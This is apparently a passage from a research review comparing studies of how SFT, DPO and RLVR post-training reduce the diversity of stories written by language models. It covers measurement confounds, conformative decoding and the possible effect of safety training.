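The large drop in stylistic variation across stories at SFT is only partly a loss, because the base model's style varied six times as much as the human writers'. Its continuations averaged about 500 words but only 12 sentences, or about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 in the original stories. The sampling temperature was 1.2, high enough to make a base model ramble. About 47% of the base model's sentences expressed conflict, compared with 20% in the human endings. The full post-training process reduced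 the model's share to 7.5%, well below the human level.

Another measure tracks a story's rhythm. Human writers stay on one subject for a few sentences and then jump to another, while a flat story moves in steps of similar size. The unevenness of these steps was 8% below the human level in the base model. SFT and DPO each widened the gap by 7 percentage points, to 15% and then 22%, and RLVR did not change it further.

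Human *New Yorker* stories differ clearly in style from the other two collections, by up to 0.61 on a scale where 0 means no difference. When the finished model continued the same stories, the largest difference between collections was 0.01, even though the prompt included at least 40% of the story and told the model to keep "the same tone, style, and narrative voice". This counts against calling this stylistic range merely suppressed, since a direct request with an example did not bring it out. However, the researchers tried only one wording and did not report the same comparison for the base model.

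### The case against DPO

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, attribute most of the damage to DPO. They had models write 50 stories for each of 53 story ideas from WritingPrompts, each with at least 50 human stories. To keep the base models on task, they started each attempt with the first 20 tokens of a different human story. They followed two older model families, OLMo 0724 and OLMo 2, through each stage of training.

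Their measures support different conclusions. The scores for variety within each story idea, including the Vendi score, fell at every stage. The steep drop at DPO appeared in recall and MAUVE, which pool all the ideas and compare the model's stories with the human ones. Recall is the share of the human stories that the model's stories cover, and MAUVE compares the overall distributions of the two collections. RLVR, which only OLMo 2 went through, had little effect.

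A low MAUVE score can reflect a lack of variety, poor quality or a change of style. Recall is better evidence because it measures how much of the range of human stories a model covers. In the researchers' wider comparison of base and tuned models, more of the tuned models' stories resembled human ones, but together they covered less of the human range, which is consistent with a real reduction in variety.

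The borrowed openings complicate the comparison because the 50 attempts at a story idea did not use the same prompt. Each opening added a little variety, such as a name, a place or a tone, which is lost if the model writes its usual story whatever the opening. The sharp drop at DPO may partly show that models became less responsive to the opening, which is a different problem from giving the same answer to the same prompt.

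Most comparisons of base and tuned models change the prompt as well as the weights. Peeperkorn and colleagues also gave finished tuned models from five families the same plain text prompt as the base models. The tuned models' stories were still significantly less varied, and adding the chat template generally reduced variety further. The change of prompt therefore explains only part of the gap in variety.

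They also propose a remedy, conformative decoding, which runs the base and tuned models side by side. At each token, it discards everything outside the tuned model's most likely 95%, then averages the two models' log-probabilities for the remaining tokens. Diversity rose modestly in four of the five model families, and the stories stayed coherent. In the fifth, Llama 3.1, variety within each story idea did not improve. The method is useful for a writer with access to both models, but because it needs the base model, it does not show that the tuned model kept the variety.

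### Why the studies blame different stages

To compare the results for stories and poems, the table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained after each of the two disputed stages. It omits Peeperkorn and colleagues' results because they present them as charts.

| Study and model | Measure | Left after SFT | Left after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Tulu 3 70B, poems | Meaning | 46% | 24% |
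| Shypula and colleagues, Tulu 3 70B, stories | AI judge | 95% | 42% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B Think, stories | Meaning | 44% | 38% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, stories | Meaning | 51% | 42% |
| Li and colleagues, Olmo 3 32B, continuations | Style | 83% | about 40% |

The measures have different scales, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, the studies agree more on how much diversity remains after DPO than on how much was lost at each stage. Four of the five rows are near 40% after DPO, but the rows range from 44% to 95% after SFT.

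Some of the spread comes from the training data. Examples from two similar teachers will narrow a model more than examples from many sources. Olmo 3's SFT examples came largely from other companies' finished chat and reasoning models, which had already been through post-training. A model that copies their answers can pick up the effects of their preference optimization before its own begins. Some of the loss that these studies attribute to SFT may therefore come from other models' preference optimization, although no experiment has measured how much.

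Karouzos and colleagues express every loss as a percentage of the base model's diversity, which makes later stages look less damaging because they start with less diversity to lose. In the Tulu poems, SFT removed 24.6 points and DPO only 10, but each roughly halved the diversity it started with. Their measure is valid for describing the total loss, but the proportion lost at each stage is a better guide to how strongly that stage narrows a model.

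Changing the sampling temperature can reverse the ranking of the stages, even when the models stay the same. Suppose a story can go one of two ways. The base model picks each plot half the time, the SFT model picks the usual one 80% of the time, and the DPO model picks it 95% of the time. The table shows the chance that two attempts by the same model have different plots.

| Temperature | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
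|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32% | 9.5% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 16% | 1.5% |

At a temperature of 1, diversity falls 18 points at SFT and 22.5 at DPO, so DPO looks worse. At 0.6, it falls 34 points at SFT and about 15 at DPO, because the lower temperature exaggerates the SFT loss and leaves little room for a DPO loss to show. The studies fit this pattern. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6 and found that stories lost more diversity at SFT. Peeperkorn and colleagues sampled at 1 and Li and colleagues at 1.2, and both found a steep drop at DPO on some of their measures. The three studies also used different tasks and models, so temperature is only a likely part of the explanation.

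Diversity loss is harder to measure at SFT than at DPO. Moving from the base model to the SFT model usually changes the prompt, removes a lot of incoherent text and alters the weights, all at the same time. Between SFT and DPO, the prompt stays the same and both models write readable stories, so a drop in diversity is more likely to be a real loss of usable variety. The evidence that DPO reduces diversity is therefore less confounded, even where the measured loss at SFT is larger.

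Tests outside fiction also implicate both stages. OLMo 2 became worse at sampling in stated proportions after SFT and again after DPO, and Fortier and colleagues found that answers to open questions were already converging after SFT alone. In every study of stories here, RLVR changed diversity much less than the earlier stages had, although less diversity was left to lose by then.

None of this shows what DPO alone would do to a base model, because in all these models it came after SFT, and a stage's effect depends on the model it starts from. Researchers can't simply run DPO first, since it needs a model that already answers requests. They could give copies of one base model different SFT, some broad and some narrow, and then apply the same DPO to each. They could also try the other remedies at every checkpoint. The SFT-only Tulu model that Yun and colleagues tested wrote more varied stories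 without its chat template, which suggests that some of the variety missing after SFT is also suppressed rather than lost.

### Safety training

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and avoid offensive material. This could narrow the range of fiction the models write, since many plots depend on crime, cruelty or danger. These studies compare checkpoints by training method, not by the purpose of the training, so they do not show how much safety training contributed to the drop in diversity.

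The closest evidence comes from Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They started with LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, after SFT on general requests only. They then trained copies of it with four preference methods, including DPO and an older form of RLHF, on about 9,700 general examples mixed with 10,800 safety examples. The training worked as intended. On one set of harmful prompts, DPO cut the share that the model wrongly answered, rather than refused, from 19.5% to 1.5%.

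Three of the four methods produced models with lower semantic diversity than the SFT model. The exception was ORPO, which keeps an instruction-tuning term in its loss and was also the weakest of the four at refusing unfamiliar harmful requests. The methods scored about the same when the researchers averaged semantic diversity with a lexical and a logical measure.

Because the general and safety examples were mixed, the drop could have come from either. To isolate the effect of safety training, a study would need to train two copies of the same SFT model on the same general preferences, add safety examples for only one, and compare their responses to a set of story prompts. None of these studies includes such a pair, so the share of the lost variety due to safety training is unknown.
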